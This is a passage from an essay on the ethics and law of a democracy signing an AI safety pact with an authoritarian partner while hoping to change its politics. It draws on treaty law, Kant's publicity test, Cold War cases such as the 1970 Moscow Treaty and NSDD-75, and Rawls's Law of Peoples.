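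A government with a convergence plan might defend the sentence by reading "system" narrowly. It could say that it wants to change what Chinese engineers and officials value, but not the Party or its institutions. The sentence might then be literally true, but a partner that asks for this assurance wants to know whether the other side is trying to change its politics, and the government knows this. On Saul's view, the careful wording would not make the government's conduct any better.

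An assurance can also be false without being a lie. A president may sincerely say that his country does not seek to change China's system while officials he has never met pick seminar guests in order to change it. He has not lied, but if those officials drafted his words or let them stand to protect the plan, they have deceived the partner through him. A government that wants to give an honest assurance therefore first has to find out what its own departments are doing.

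A democracy that publicly describes its aims also has to keep checking that the description is still true. Carson allows that withholding can become deception when a promise or a clear expectation requires disclosure, and a public assurance creates such an expectation. Suppose a democracy signs with only a hope, truthfully says that it does not seek to change its partner's system, and three years later begins choosing evaluators for their political effect. The partner still relies on the old statement. If the democracy keeps quiet to preserve that reliance, it is deceiving the partner, even though the statement was true when it was made. To avoid this, it has to drop the plan or withdraw the assurance.

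## Does treaty law treat such a hope as bad faith?

Treaty law does not treat a private hope for political change as bad faith. Its rules on good faith concern what a state tells its partner and how it carries out the agreement. The separate rule against intervention mainly concerns coercion. A state may break these rules if it acts on the hope, for instance by misusing rights the pact gives it.

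Most of the good-faith rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). China is a party, but the United States signed and never ratified it. American officials still accept much of it as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the convention. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. The parallel press statements of September 2026 probably do not qualify, since neither government seems to have intended to be legally bound. The imagined three-clause pact would qualify if the two governments meant it to be binding.

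### What good faith covers

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect, unless the state makes clear that it will not join. A democracy would break this rule if, before the pact took effect, it destroyed the records its laboratories need for reporting incidents. Hoping for freer elections in the partner's country would not break the rule, because the pact could still prevent accidents just as well.

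Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, which requires more than literal compliance. In the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case (1997), about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that parties must apply a treaty reasonably, so that its purpose can be achieved. A government that sent every incident report on time, but in a format the other parties couldn't read, would not be performing the pact in good faith.

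Article 31 also requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The democracy's private hopes therefore don't add to its partner's obligations. A democracy that hoped publishing test results would lead to a freer press cannot later insist that "publish" means letting newspapers attack the government over the results. One side's document counts as context only if the other side accepts it as related to the treaty, so it matters whether West Germany's 1970 letter recording its hope for reunification was accepted in this way.

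Private conditions have no legal effect either. Under Article 23, a state that uses a reservation to exclude or modify part of a treaty must put it in writing and send it to the other parties. A democracy that secretly decides to report incidents only while its partner liberalises still owes every report. It breaches Article 26 only when it withholds a report, even if its promise was insincere.

### When silence could be fraud

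Article 49 lets a state invoke another negotiating state's fraud to invalidate its consent if that fraud led it to conclude the treaty. The convention grew out of the International Law Commission's 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*. In its commentary on those articles, the commission said that fraudulent conduct included "any false statements, misrepresentations or other deceitful proceedings" that lead a state to give consent it would not otherwise have given. That seems broad enough to cover a negotiator who misleads with true statements, but the deceived state would also have to show that the deception made it sign.

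In an earlier draft of the treaty rules, prepared for the International Law Commission in 1963, Humphrey Waldock proposed that fraud should include concealing a material fact to obtain consent. This would apply only if the concealing state alone knew or controlled the fact, and if good faith required full disclosure in the circumstances. Waldock compared these cases to insurance contracts and gave the example of a water-sharing treaty where one state knows of an underground stream and says nothing.

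Waldock was less sure about the Webster–Ashburton Treaty of 1842, which settled part of the border between the United States and Canada. The Americans had kept quiet about a relevant map, but Britain never called this fraud. Waldock thought the Americans might have had no duty to disclose a map that the British could have obtained themselves.

The commission left Waldock's wording on concealment out of the 1966 text. It chose to state the general idea of fraud and leave the limits to practice and tribunals, so the omission does not rule out fraud by silence. Commercial law is more explicit. Under the contract principles published by UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute for private law, a party may avoid a contract because of "fraudulent non-disclosure" of something that fair dealing required the other side to reveal.

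Even under Waldock's draft, a bare hope would be hard to count as fraud because, like a seller's lowest price, it is not part of what the other side receives. In an AI pact, the nearest equivalent of the underground stream would be a known flaw in a test that both governments rely on. A secret plan to choose evaluators for their political influence would be closer to fraud than a hope is, because it changes the evaluators' visits and only the democracy knows about it.

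If the partner did prove fraud, the commission's draft would let it cancel either the whole treaty or just the clauses the fraud concerned. For example, it could drop the visits and keep the 72-hour reports. But it could lose the right to cancel if it discovered the fraud and then carried on as though the treaty were valid.

Such a case would have almost no precedent. Waldock found no recorded instance of a state claiming to annul or denounce a treaty because of fraud. Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, says that states rarely claim invalidity on any ground. He cites a former British Foreign Office lawyer who, in more than 35 years of practice, met only one suggestion that an existing treaty might be invalid. The title comes from the legal scholar Philip Allott, who rejected the idea that a treaty is a meeting of minds. If Allott is right, two governments can make a valid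 treaty while wanting different things from it.

### The Court's distinction between conditions and reasons

The closest judicial discussion of unspoken motives is probably the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948). The Soviet Union had withheld its vote for Italy and Finland because it was not sure that Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania would be admitted too. The General Assembly asked the Court whether a member could attach such a condition to its vote.

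Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. The Court held, by nine votes to six, that these were the only conditions and that a member could not make its consent depend on any others, including the admission of other countries.

The Court said that the reasons in a member's mind were "obviously subject to no control", and that the Assembly could hardly have meant to ask about them. The question could therefore concern only what a member said about the vote it proposed to cast. A government that announced "We will admit Italy only if you admit Romania" was imposing an unlawful condition, but the Court could not rule on a government that voted against Italy for the same reason without saying so.

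In *Dissenting Opinion by Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, Sir Arnold McNair and Read* (1948), four of the dissenters found it strange that a member would be free to vote for a reason but forbidden to mention it in the debate. They thought this would discourage frank discussion and might undermine good faith. They accepted that nobody can uncover the hidden reasons for a vote and that no legal procedure exists to correct an improper vote, but they insisted that legal rules still apply to voting. In their view, members could rely openly on any relevant political consideration, provided they acted in good faith and respected the Charter.

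The Soviet judge, Krylov (1948), warned in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Krylov* that requiring members' real reasons to fit the list might lead to "hypocritical declarations". In a separate dissent (International Court of Justice, 1948), the Yugoslav judge, Milovan Zoričič, pointed out that members had no duty to explain their votes. Krylov thought that an applicant's domestic affairs were not a proper reason for opposing it, but Zoričič would have let members weigh every kind of political consideration.

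When Australia proposed that members follow the opinion, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, said that no such opinion existed. According to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, he argued that two of the nine judges in the majority had written separately that political considerations could count.

The opinion's distinction between a condition and a reason is useful for an AI pact. If a democracy demands political reform before it will sign, the partner can see the demand and refuse it, but a democracy that signs because it hopes for reform is not demanding anything. The democracy also has more freedom than a UN member voting on admission, because no treaty lists the only grounds on which it may agree to or refuse an AI pact. But the Court was explaining what it had been asked, so its remark about mental reasons does not establish that motives never matter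 in law.

A state's motives can matter when a treaty grants a right for a particular purpose. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan relied on a treaty exception for killing whales for scientific research. The International Court of Justice said a programme could qualify even if some officials had other motives, but the research aims alone had to justify the programme as designed and carried out. Japan's programme failed this test, partly because the Court found its planned catches unreasonable in relation to its research aims.

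The same reasoning would apply to the laboratory visits. If the democracy sends ten evaluators because the tests need ten, its foreign minister may also hope they make a political impression. If it sends thirty and only ten can run a test, safety does not justify the other twenty.

### Intervention and coercion

A state must also respect other states' right to run their own affairs, whether or not it has a treaty with them. The UN General Assembly declared in 1965 that no state may intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". Its *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) restated the rule and condemned coercion aimed at a state's political independence.

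The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The Court ruled that this was unlawful intervention, because a state may not use coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its choice of political system. It was enough that the United States had backed the rebels in order to coerce Nicaragua, so the Court did not need to settle whether Washington wanted to overthrow the government or only to change its policies.

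On this standard, a democracy that only hopes to change its partner's values has applied no pressure and so has not intervened, even if that hope helped persuade it to sign.

An exchange programme meant to persuade the partner's engineers is also lawful if the democracy presents it honestly and the partner can decline. Beijing could object that the 1965 declaration condemned armed intervention and "all other forms of interference" against a state's political and cultural elements. It could stretch that wording to cover a seminar on whistleblowing. But the argument is weak under the Court's coercion standard, because the engineers and their government are free to reject what they hear.

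Suppose the democracy secretly tells its evaluators to identify discontented engineers and put them in touch with opposition groups. This would very probably breach Article 26, because the partner admitted the evaluators to check safety tests. It may also be intervention, but that is less certain. The partner could say that secret political work deprives it of a free choice, while the democracy would reply that nobody has been forced to do anything. If the evaluators have diplomatic status, the partner has a simpler complaint, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) forbids them to interfere in the host state's internal affairs, whether or not they use coercion.

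A threat to end safety cooperation unless the partner reforms comes closest to coercion, because it targets the choice of political system, which the Court said must remain free. But states may generally refuse to help one another. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo, and the Court did not regard these measures as breaches of the rule against intervention.

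The court did find that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A safety pact would likewise limit how a democracy can press for reform. Before signing, the democracy can probably ask for political reforms in return for a pact. After signing, it cannot withhold the 72-hour reports to get them, because it has promised to send those reports. If the pact lets either side leave after six months' notice, the democracy may use that clause, but it must keep reporting until the six months are over.

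A partner that depends on the reports to prevent a disaster could still argue that a threat to leave is coercive. Losing a sugar quota is much less serious than missing a warning about an AI system that is attacking hospitals. The Nicaragua judgment does not settle how much dependence would turn a lawful refusal to cooperate into coercion.

### Accusing a state that has kept the rules

Suppose the democracy sends every report on time, chooses its evaluators for their skill and never lies about the pact. A Chinese official then learns from a retired minister's memoir that the cabinet had hoped for political change, and accuses the democracy of bad faith. The official could be right about the hope and still have no legal claim.

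The accusation of bad faith might be a prediction that the democracy will act on its hope later. The democracy's conduct can support or weaken that accusation. If the democracy keeps sending the reports after its partner jails a group of dissidents, the official has less reason to think the reports depended on liberalisation.

The official might instead mean that the democracy should have been open about its reasons. Perfect compliance does not answer that complaint. If the democracy kept quiet only because openness would have ended the talks, the official has a stronger moral case, even though the democracy broke no rule of treaty law.

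## Could the hope be declared openly?

A democracy could usually admit that it merely hopes to change its partner's values without wrecking a safety pact. West Germany went further in 1970, when it gave Moscow a written statement of its political aim on the day the two countries signed a treaty. A concealed plan to change the partner is harder to announce, because it may work only while the partner doesn't know about it. Immanuel Kant thought that a policy that depends on secrecy in this way must be unjust. His idea is the source of the publicity test, which asks whether a government could openly declare a policy without defeating it.

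### Kant's two rules

Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) begins with the rule that a peace treaty is invalid if a signatory has secretly kept back a reason for a future war. He was thinking of exhausted rulers who stop fighting and say nothing about an old claim, but mean to revive it when conditions improve. He wrote that such a treaty is only a truce and is "made in bad faith".

Kant's rule is about peace treaties signed by states that are planning another war. Extended to safety pacts, it would apply to a democracy that signed to buy time and meant to attack once it had pulled ahead in AI. It would not apply to a democracy that hopes its partner will free its press but means to keep the pact however the partner's politics turn out. Kant could hardly have objected to the hope itself, because he published a similar one in the same essay. He called for every state to have a republican constitution,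 by which he meant representative government with separate executive and legislative powers. He also forbade states to interfere by force in one another's constitutions.

Kant's second rule, which comes in an appendix, is that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its *maxim*, the rule the agent is acting on, is incompatible with being made public. He reasoned that if I have to hide my maxim because everyone would oppose it, their opposition shows that it threatens them all.

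In one of Kant's examples, a ruler promises to aid another country but thinks he may break the promise if his own state's survival is at stake, since he would then be acting as his people's servant and not as the sovereign who promised. Kant argued that if the ruler published this maxim, other states would avoid him or unite against him. The same would happen to a democracy that announced it would stop sending incident reports if its partner failed to liberalise, because the partner could not rely on the reports.

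Kant cautioned that although a policy that fails the test is wrong, one that passes is not necessarily right, because a state with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal its plans. An awkward consequence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), is that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims may pass.

A powerful democracy could exploit a weaker partner's dependence and declare its hope openly. A small authoritarian state that depended on American warnings about dangerous AI systems might have to accept laboratory visits even if Washington said they were designed to change the state's politics. Washington could then be candid simply because its partner had no choice. A fairer test is whether a democracy could make the same announcement to a partner that was able to refuse, as China probably is.

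### When a refusal counts against the policy

Applying the test by asking whether the partner would still sign after hearing about the hope can give the wrong answer. Police who plan a raid on the mafia cannot announce the date, because the suspects would hide, but few people would think this makes the raid unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example to ask why a policy should be unjust just because publicity would defeat it.

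The American legal philosopher David Luban suggested in *The Publicity Principle* (1996) that when publicity would defeat a policy, this is a sign of injustice only if whatever defeats it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafia, for example, has no such grounds for evading the police. The encyclopedia endorses Luban's answer.

If the democracy declared its hope, an authoritarian government would probably have mixed reasons for refusing to sign. If its leaders refuse because they fear that their engineers will come to like free speech, their refusal is weak evidence against the democracy's policy. But they have a good reason to refuse if they fear that evaluators admitted to check safety tests will recruit dissidents, or if they doubt that the democracy will keep sending reports if reform doesn't come.

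This leaves the democracy judging its partner's reasons, and a government that wants a regime to change will be tempted to dismiss all of its objections. Carson's Golden Rule test helps correct for this. If Americans would turn away evaluators picked by a Chinese propaganda department, they should accept the same reason when Beijing gives it.

The result also depends on how a government describes its policy. "We invite the engineers who will be easiest to win over" would fail, while "We invite engineers who will benefit from the visit" would pass, even though both might describe the same guest list. According to the encyclopedia, there is no settled rule for how general a maxim should be, and publicity is more likely to defeat a specific one. For a pact, it seems reasonable to describe the policy in as much detail as the partner needs to know what it is agreeing to. That includes how the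 democracy will choose the visitors, what they will do, and when the democracy would stop complying. It does not include the democracy's lowest acceptable offer, which the democracy may keep secret for much the same reason that the police may keep the date of the raid secret.

The test also does not require anyone to publish anything. It is hypothetical, and it applies to the maxim, not the agent's actual motives. A government can keep a hope private and still pass, provided it could have announced the policy it is following.

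### Announcing each grade of hope

A bare hope guides no action, so the only policy to test is the ordinary one of signing a useful safety pact. The democracy's foreign minister could tell her counterpart, "We would be glad to see your country become freer, and nothing in this pact depends on it." This might irritate him, but it would give him no reason to expect fewer or worse reports.

If the hope is one of the democracy's reasons for signing, the democracy would have to say that it is signing partly because contact might open up its partner's politics, and that it will keep the terms whether or not this happens. A confident partner might not mind, since it gets the same protection either way. A nervous one might cut the visits short, which would make the pact somewhat less useful but would not destroy it. The partner's best reason for refusing altogether would be doubt that the democracy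 would keep the terms, since a democracy that would not have signed without the hope might leave if it is disappointed. The democracy could address this doubt by accepting a long notice period for withdrawal.

Whether a convergence plan could be declared openly depends on how it is meant to work. The evening seminar on whistleblowing could still work if its purpose were announced, because an argument can persuade people who know that someone is trying to persuade them. Secretly selecting impressionable engineers would fail once announced, because the partner would send different ones. The partner would be right to do so, since it agreed to the meetings for the sake of safety.

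A pretext normally fails when it is made public, but its defenders have one reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of courts whose real goal is to keep the peace, and whose rulings people accept more readily if they believe the goal is justice. Announcing the real goal would defeat the purpose. But officials might be able to publish a more general maxim, that they should let people think they are pursuing one legitimate goal when that is the best way to pursue another. Defenders of a pretext could argue the same way, since safety and political freedom are both legitimate goals.

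Even the general maxim would be self-defeating between rivals, though. If a democracy announced that its stated purposes might hide better ones, its partner would have to doubt every purpose it stated, even in an emergency call on the incident channel.

### West Germany tells Moscow what it wants

On 15 July 1963, Egon Bahr, press chief to West Berlin's mayor, Willy Brandt, spoke at a Protestant academy in the Bavarian town of Tutzing. In the speech, *Change through Rapprochement* (Bahr, 1963), he took up what he described as the American strategy for peace, that communist rule "should be changed, not eliminated". He thought it futile to try to topple the East German government directly, because the Soviet Union would never let the country be taken from it. Any change would therefore have to come from the existing regime, with Soviet approval. He proposed more trade and an easier life for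 ordinary East Germans, in the hope that a less frightened government would ease border controls.

This was a convergence plan, and Bahr announced it publicly. But he was a city official addressing West Germans seven years before the treaty with Moscow, so no partner yet had to decide whether to sign an agreement.

Stefan Müller, a historian at the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to Brandt's Social Democratic Party, describes the concept in *Die historische Entspannungspolitik und der russische Angriff auf die Ukraine* (2023). In his account, the West was to credibly renounce interference in the communist states' internal affairs while still aiming at change within them. Bahr wanted relief for the population in "homeopathic doses", small enough to avoid a revolution that Soviet troops would crush. Non-interference is compatible with seeking change if the communist governments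 choose the reforms themselves. But an East German official could still fairly wonder how far to trust the promise, since Bahr had explained that it was meant to help bring about change.

Writers on the period often credit Otto Winzer, East Germany's foreign minister, with calling Bahr's idea "aggression in felt slippers". The attribution is uncertain because the remark is usually quoted without a speech or date. Winzer was also not yet foreign minister when Bahr spoke. The Bundesarchiv's *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik*, a collection of official papers, lists him as deputy minister in January 1963.

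East German economic policy offers better evidence of the regime's alarm. *Ulbricht's Grand Design*, a study of East German planning, finds that Walter Ulbricht's government repeatedly cited the challenge of *Ostpolitik*, West Germany's new policy towards the communist East, to justify its changes of course in 1968–70. It also finds that the leaders had real grounds for worrying about the political dangers.

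East Germany negotiated anyway. In a conversation recorded in the Wilson Center's digital archive, Winzer told his West German counterpart, Walter Scheel, that many questions required direct contact between their ministries. In *Ein Vertrag von historischer Tragweite*, Winzer (1973) recommended a treaty on basic relations with West Germany to the East German parliament, calling it historic for peace in Europe and far beyond. He may still have feared Bahr's strategy, but East Germany badly wanted other countries to recognise it as a state, and it had little freedom to hold out once Moscow wanted better relations with Bonn.

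The Soviet Union had settled its own terms with West Germany first. Brandt became chancellor in 1969, and Bahr conducted the talks in Moscow the following year, according to CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of European history. Soviet leaders wanted West Germany to accept the borders left by the Second World War. Brandt's government was willing to do so, but it could not give up the goal of reunification. The preamble to West Germany's constitution called on Germans to achieve unity "in free self-determination", and the opposition was ready to accuse Brandt of abandoning that goal.

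The negotiators dealt with this partly through the treaty's wording. Moscow had wanted to call the borders unchangeable, but Bonn held out for "inviolable", because a border that nobody may violate can still move by agreement. Bonn could not get German unity into the treaty, so Bahr and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed a separate letter that West Germany would write and Moscow would receive without contradicting. Scheel concluded the arrangement in the final round of talks that summer.

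West Germany and the Soviet Union signed the Moscow Treaty on 12 August 1970. West Germany's one-sentence letter, printed with the treaty in German History in Documents and Images' *The Moscow Treaty* (1970), declares that the treaty does not contradict the country's political aim of working for a peaceful Europe where Germans would become one nation again "in free self-determination". The quoted phrase comes from West Germany's constitution.

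The letter was not part of the treaty, and it did not oblige Moscow to help with reunification or approve of it. Under the Vienna Convention's rule on context, its legal value depended on whether the Soviet Union had accepted it as related to the treaty. The convention was not yet in force, but lawyers widely regard that rule as customary law. Soviet officials knew the letter was coming and took it without protest, which supports the West German view that they had accepted it. A Soviet lawyer could have replied that receiving the letter did not amount to accepting it. Even on the West German reading, the letter only made it hard for Moscow to complain later that Bonn was breaking the treaty by pursuing unity peacefully.

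Soviet leaders could tolerate the letter because it contained nothing new to them and they were getting the borders they wanted. They also wanted a European security conference, which eventually produced the Helsinki Final Act. The historian Petri Hakkarainen describes how Brandt's government used the conference as a bargaining chip, including in Bahr's negotiations in Moscow.

A democracy could copy West Germany's method in an AI pact by stating its political aim to the partner in writing before the pact becomes binding. But West Germany's letter was about Germany's future, not the Soviet Union's government. Free self-determination for East Germans did threaten a communist regime that Soviet troops were stationed there to protect. Still, Beijing would find it much harder to accept a letter saying that an AI pact does not contradict the aim of a democratic China.

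### Reagan's secret directive

On 17 January 1983, President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 75, a secret order titled *U.S. Relations with the USSR*. It directed the American government to resist Soviet expansion, negotiate agreements based on strict reciprocity, and promote, "within the narrow limits available to us", change in the Soviet Union towards a more pluralistic political and economic system.

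The aim of changing the Soviet government was public, not hidden behind the negotiations as a suspicious partner might fear. The directive refers to the president's "London initiative", which Reagan had announced to the British Parliament in June 1982. In that speech he described "a plan and a hope for the long term", the march of freedom and democracy that would leave Marxism-Leninism on the ash heap of history. In a televised address in January 1984, he said that he had been open about his view of the Soviet system and that the two countries could still deal with each other.

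The secrecy applied more to the methods. The directive told officials to exploit weaknesses within the Soviet bloc and encourage Moscow's allies to distance themselves from it, and it set out how Washington would press its own allies to restrict trade and credit. Much of this is like the date of the police raid, because a government can defend a policy of competing with a rival without publishing each move.

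The passage on cultural, educational and scientific exchanges is closer to the laboratory visits in an AI pact. Officials were to expand exchanges that could promote "positive evolutionary change within the Soviet system", which meant favouring some forms of contact for their political effect. Washington might have been able to say so openly, because the Soviet government had its own reasons for wanting contact with American institutions and, according to the directive, would be expected to approach private American sponsors if official channels closed. But a negotiator who chose an exchange for its political effect and proposed it as pure science would have been hiding something about what the Soviet side was getting.

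The directive made political change and arms control parts of one strategy, but it did not ask negotiators to choose missile limits for their effect on Soviet politics. American proposals were to seek balanced and verifiable reductions to equal levels of comparable weapons, and the directive described such agreements as a means to national security and global stability. It also called for making Moscow answer for its human rights record, and it told officials to resist an agenda focused mainly on arms.

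The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, fits that description. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it let inspectors verify compliance. Its preamble mentions the devastating consequences of nuclear war and the need for strategic stability, but not political systems. The United States would have wanted these terms even if the Soviet Union had stayed communist for another century. Reagan had called on Gorbachev to tear down the Berlin Wall in a speech in West Berlin six months before the signing.

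Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983 because new American missiles were arriving in Western Europe. Agreement later came within reach largely because of a change in Moscow. Gorbachev took power in 1985, wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, and began to loosen the political system for his own reasons. A leader who is already reforming has less to fear from foreigners who hope for reform. Xi Jinping is not loosening China's political system, so Gorbachev's tolerance is a poor guide to how Beijing would respond.

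### The Soviet hope for communism

Soviet leaders openly hoped and expected that communism would replace capitalism everywhere, and they said that peaceful relations with the West would help. The Communist Party's 1961 programme described peaceful coexistence as "a specific form of class struggle". In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements limiting strategic weapons, along with a statement of basic principles that committed both countries to non-interference and to peaceful coexistence, a phrase Moscow had defined in print eleven years earlier.

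Brezhnev repeated the doctrine to the party's congress on 24 February 1976. He said that *détente*, the relaxation of tension between the two blocs, did not abolish the laws of class struggle, and that nobody should expect it to reconcile communists to capitalist exploitation. He added that "we make no secret of the fact" that détente created better conditions for building socialism and communism. He was speaking to communists, but Moscow published the speech for the world to read.

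Brezhnev therefore had a good defence against any charge of concealing the hope, but American critics of détente treated his openness as further evidence against him. The historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet leaders saw détente as a safer way of continuing the struggle. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the exiled Russian novelist, had told American trade unionists in 1975 that a genuine détente would require an end to ideological warfare. Soviet and Cuban support for one side in Angola's civil war seemed to prove such critics right. In 1976 President Gerald Ford stopped using the word "détente" while Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination.

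The critics had a point that a state's declared hope helps its partner predict what it may try to do. But a state that declares its hope has hidden nothing, and the declaration alone doesn't show bad faith. In the 1972 principles, both countries had recognised that seeking unilateral advantage at the other's expense was inconsistent with their aims. If Moscow went back on that in Angola, its conduct there was the offence, and would have been just as bad had Brezhnev never mentioned class struggle. Solzhenitsyn's condition is too strict for a narrow pact, because rivals could cooperate against a shared danger only after they had stopped trying to win the argument between them.

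Pipes later joined the staff of Reagan's National Security Council, where he drafted much of Directive 75. He had attacked Moscow for negotiating while struggling to change the other side, but he helped write a similar combination into American policy. He could have answered that political pluralism is a better goal than one-party rule. Most liberals would agree, but that defends only what the United States hoped for. It does not explain why signing agreements while holding such a hope would be dishonest for Moscow but not for Washington.

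Candour may have hurt the Soviet side somewhat. The 1972 agreements survived Brezhnev's speech, but the Senate never approved the next strategic arms treaty, signed in 1979. President Jimmy Carter asked it to delay the vote after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. The treaty's opponents could also quote years of open Soviet talk about class struggle, though the invasion did far more damage to the treaty's chances.

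### How far the cases reach

In all three cases a government openly wanted political change in its partner or its partner's ally, and the two sides still reached agreements. So declaring such a hope does not always prevent agreement. A minister who says her government could never tell its partner about the hope needs a reason specific to this partner and this pact.

The three cases cannot show that declaring a hope is generally safe. They are famous because they produced treaties, and talks that collapsed early because someone declared such a hope would leave less of a record. All three involve the Soviet Union during the nuclear standoff, when both sides had unusually strong reasons to sign. Nobody knows whether the negotiations would have gone faster if the hopes had stayed private.

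The hopes were also well known by the time anyone signed. China has likewise long suspected Washington of wanting to change its system, but an official declaration could still do harm even if it revealed nothing new. A leader can more easily ignore what he assumes foreigners privately think than a signed letter that rivals in his own party can quote against him.

### One message at home, another abroad

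Officials who don't mention the hope to the partner may be tempted to say too much about it to their own voters. A legislature that dislikes dealing with an authoritarian state may vote for a pact if it is promised that contact will transform the partner. President Bill Clinton argued for trade this way in March 2000, when he said that by joining the World Trade Organization, China was agreeing to import "one of democracy's most cherished values", economic freedom.

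Suppose a minister tells her parliament that the laboratory visits will make the partner's politics more open, then tells the partner that her government does not seek to change its system. Both statements could be true, because she may be predicting a result that her government is doing nothing to produce. But if officials are choosing evaluators to produce that result, her assurance to the partner is false. If she made the prediction only to win votes and does not believe it, she has deceived her parliament and probably also alarmed the partner, whose embassy reads the debates, about a plan that does not exist.

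Luban held that hypocritical action cannot withstand publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity* says he may be right about people whose words do not match their deeds, but that the case is different when their words do not match a belief that never shows in their behaviour. A minister who denies a plan her government is acting on has words that do not match her deeds, while one who tactfully leaves a mere hope out of her speeches abroad only keeps a belief to herself.

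The encyclopedia's notes use the term "double language" for saying one thing in secret deliberation and the opposite to the public, and they leave the question of whether this is always unacceptable to a theory of democracy. For a pact, there is good reason to be stricter about what a government tells its own citizens, because it works for them and they and their representatives are deciding whether to authorise the agreement. The government may stay silent about its hopes in front of a rival, but it has no similar excuse for misleading its parliament about what the pact is likely to achieve.

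Brandt had to assure West Germans that he had not signed away reunification, and his government told Moscow the same thing, in the same words, by letter. The West German parliament passed the treaty in May 1972, with most of the opposition abstaining. A democracy signing an AI pact could make it a rule to send its partner, in writing and before the signing, whatever its ministers promise at home about the partner's political future. Ministers would then have a reason not to tell parliament anything they would be embarrassed to send to Beijing.

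## Is it disrespectful to hope that another society will change its values?

Hoping that another society will change its values is not disrespectful in itself. John Rawls, who wrote at length about the respect that liberal societies owe to others, expressed this hope in print. But he thought that liberal governments should do very little to bring it about. He meant these limits to protect only societies that treat their own members tolerably well, and China's government probably does not meet his conditions.

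### The hope Rawls allows

In section 7.2 of *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) rejects the view that the foreign policy of a reasonably just liberal society should be "gradually to shape all not yet liberal societies in a liberal direction". Supporters of this view argue that non-liberal societies always deserve some political, economic or military sanction because they fail to treat their members as free and equal. Rawls replies that this begs the question, because we cannot assume that a society deserves sanctions just for not being liberal until we have worked out fair principles for relations between societies.

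Rawls thinks liberal societies should tolerate some non-liberal ones, which he calls decent peoples. To him, toleration means accepting them as equals as well as refraining from sanctions. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but people of other religions can practise without fear, and the government has to answer people who object to its policies. Rawls argues that denying respect to such a country would wound its members' self-respect and cause bitterness.

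Rawls still believes that liberal democracy is better. In section 7.3 he says that liberal peoples should have confidence in their convictions. They should suppose that a decent society is more likely to see the advantages of liberal institutions if they respect it, and that it may then "take steps toward becoming more liberal on its own". This is a bare hope, since it calls for no action beyond the respect that liberal peoples owe anyway. But Rawls also says that a climate of mutual respect encourages liberal reform, and he counts this as a reason to tolerate the lack of liberal justice in decent societies. So his own argument for toleration contains something of a motivating hope.

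Williams (2021), in *Beyond Democracy Promotion*, finds an ambiguity in Rawls, who wants liberal peoples to respect decent societies for as long as they stay decent but also recommends restraint because it is more likely to produce liberal reform. If Kazanistan's foreign minister learned that a democracy treated her country as an equal because this seemed the quickest way to make it liberal, she would have good reason to doubt that the democracy respected her country at all. Williams thinks liberal peoples should not see decent societies as democracies-in-waiting, and should accept that they may keep their institutions forever. Hoping for change is therefore compatible with respect if the democracy would go on respecting Kazanistan after giving up that hope.

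### What a government may do about it

In section 11.3 Rawls asks whether anyone should offer a decent society incentives to become more liberal. He offers only brief suggestions. An organisation like the United Nations should not, because this would cause conflict among its members. A liberal government should not make subsidies for this purpose part of its foreign policy either, because self-determination is an important good for a people and liberal foreign policy should not even appear coercive. Private citizens may raise money for the purpose, and a decent society may ask for a loan to pay for its own reforms, on the same terms as any other loan.

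Under these rules, a democracy that signed a safety pact with Kazanistan could not offer it extra computing equipment in return for a freer press. It also could not trade the benefits of AI for support in promoting democracy, as Dario Amodei proposed. A private foundation could pay for an evening seminar on whistleblowing if Kazanistan's engineers were free to attend. But if the democracy's government evaluators ran the seminar during their laboratory visits, the democracy would be promoting political reform with access it had gained for safety.

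Williams thinks Rawls rules out even "soft" promotion of democracy by governments. In support, he reports the philosopher David Reidy's arguments that pressing a decent society to change shows too little respect for its members, who already have ways to seek reform, and fails to treat the society as an equal that makes its own decisions. *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples* (Shang, 2021) quotes a historical argument from Reidy. Women lacked equal voting rights in England and the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, so if only full democracies had a right against interference, other states could have used coercion against both countries to win women the vote.

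These arguments are more convincing against sanctions than against an open invitation to a seminar, which a country can refuse without losing anything. Rawls also says, in section 11.2, that liberal societies have a right to raise critical objections to decent societies, and that doing so is consistent with the decent societies' integrity.

### Is China a decent people?

The first of Rawls's two criteria for decency is that a society must have no aggressive aims and must pursue its interests through trade, diplomacy and other peaceful means. If it seeks wider influence, it must leave other societies independent.

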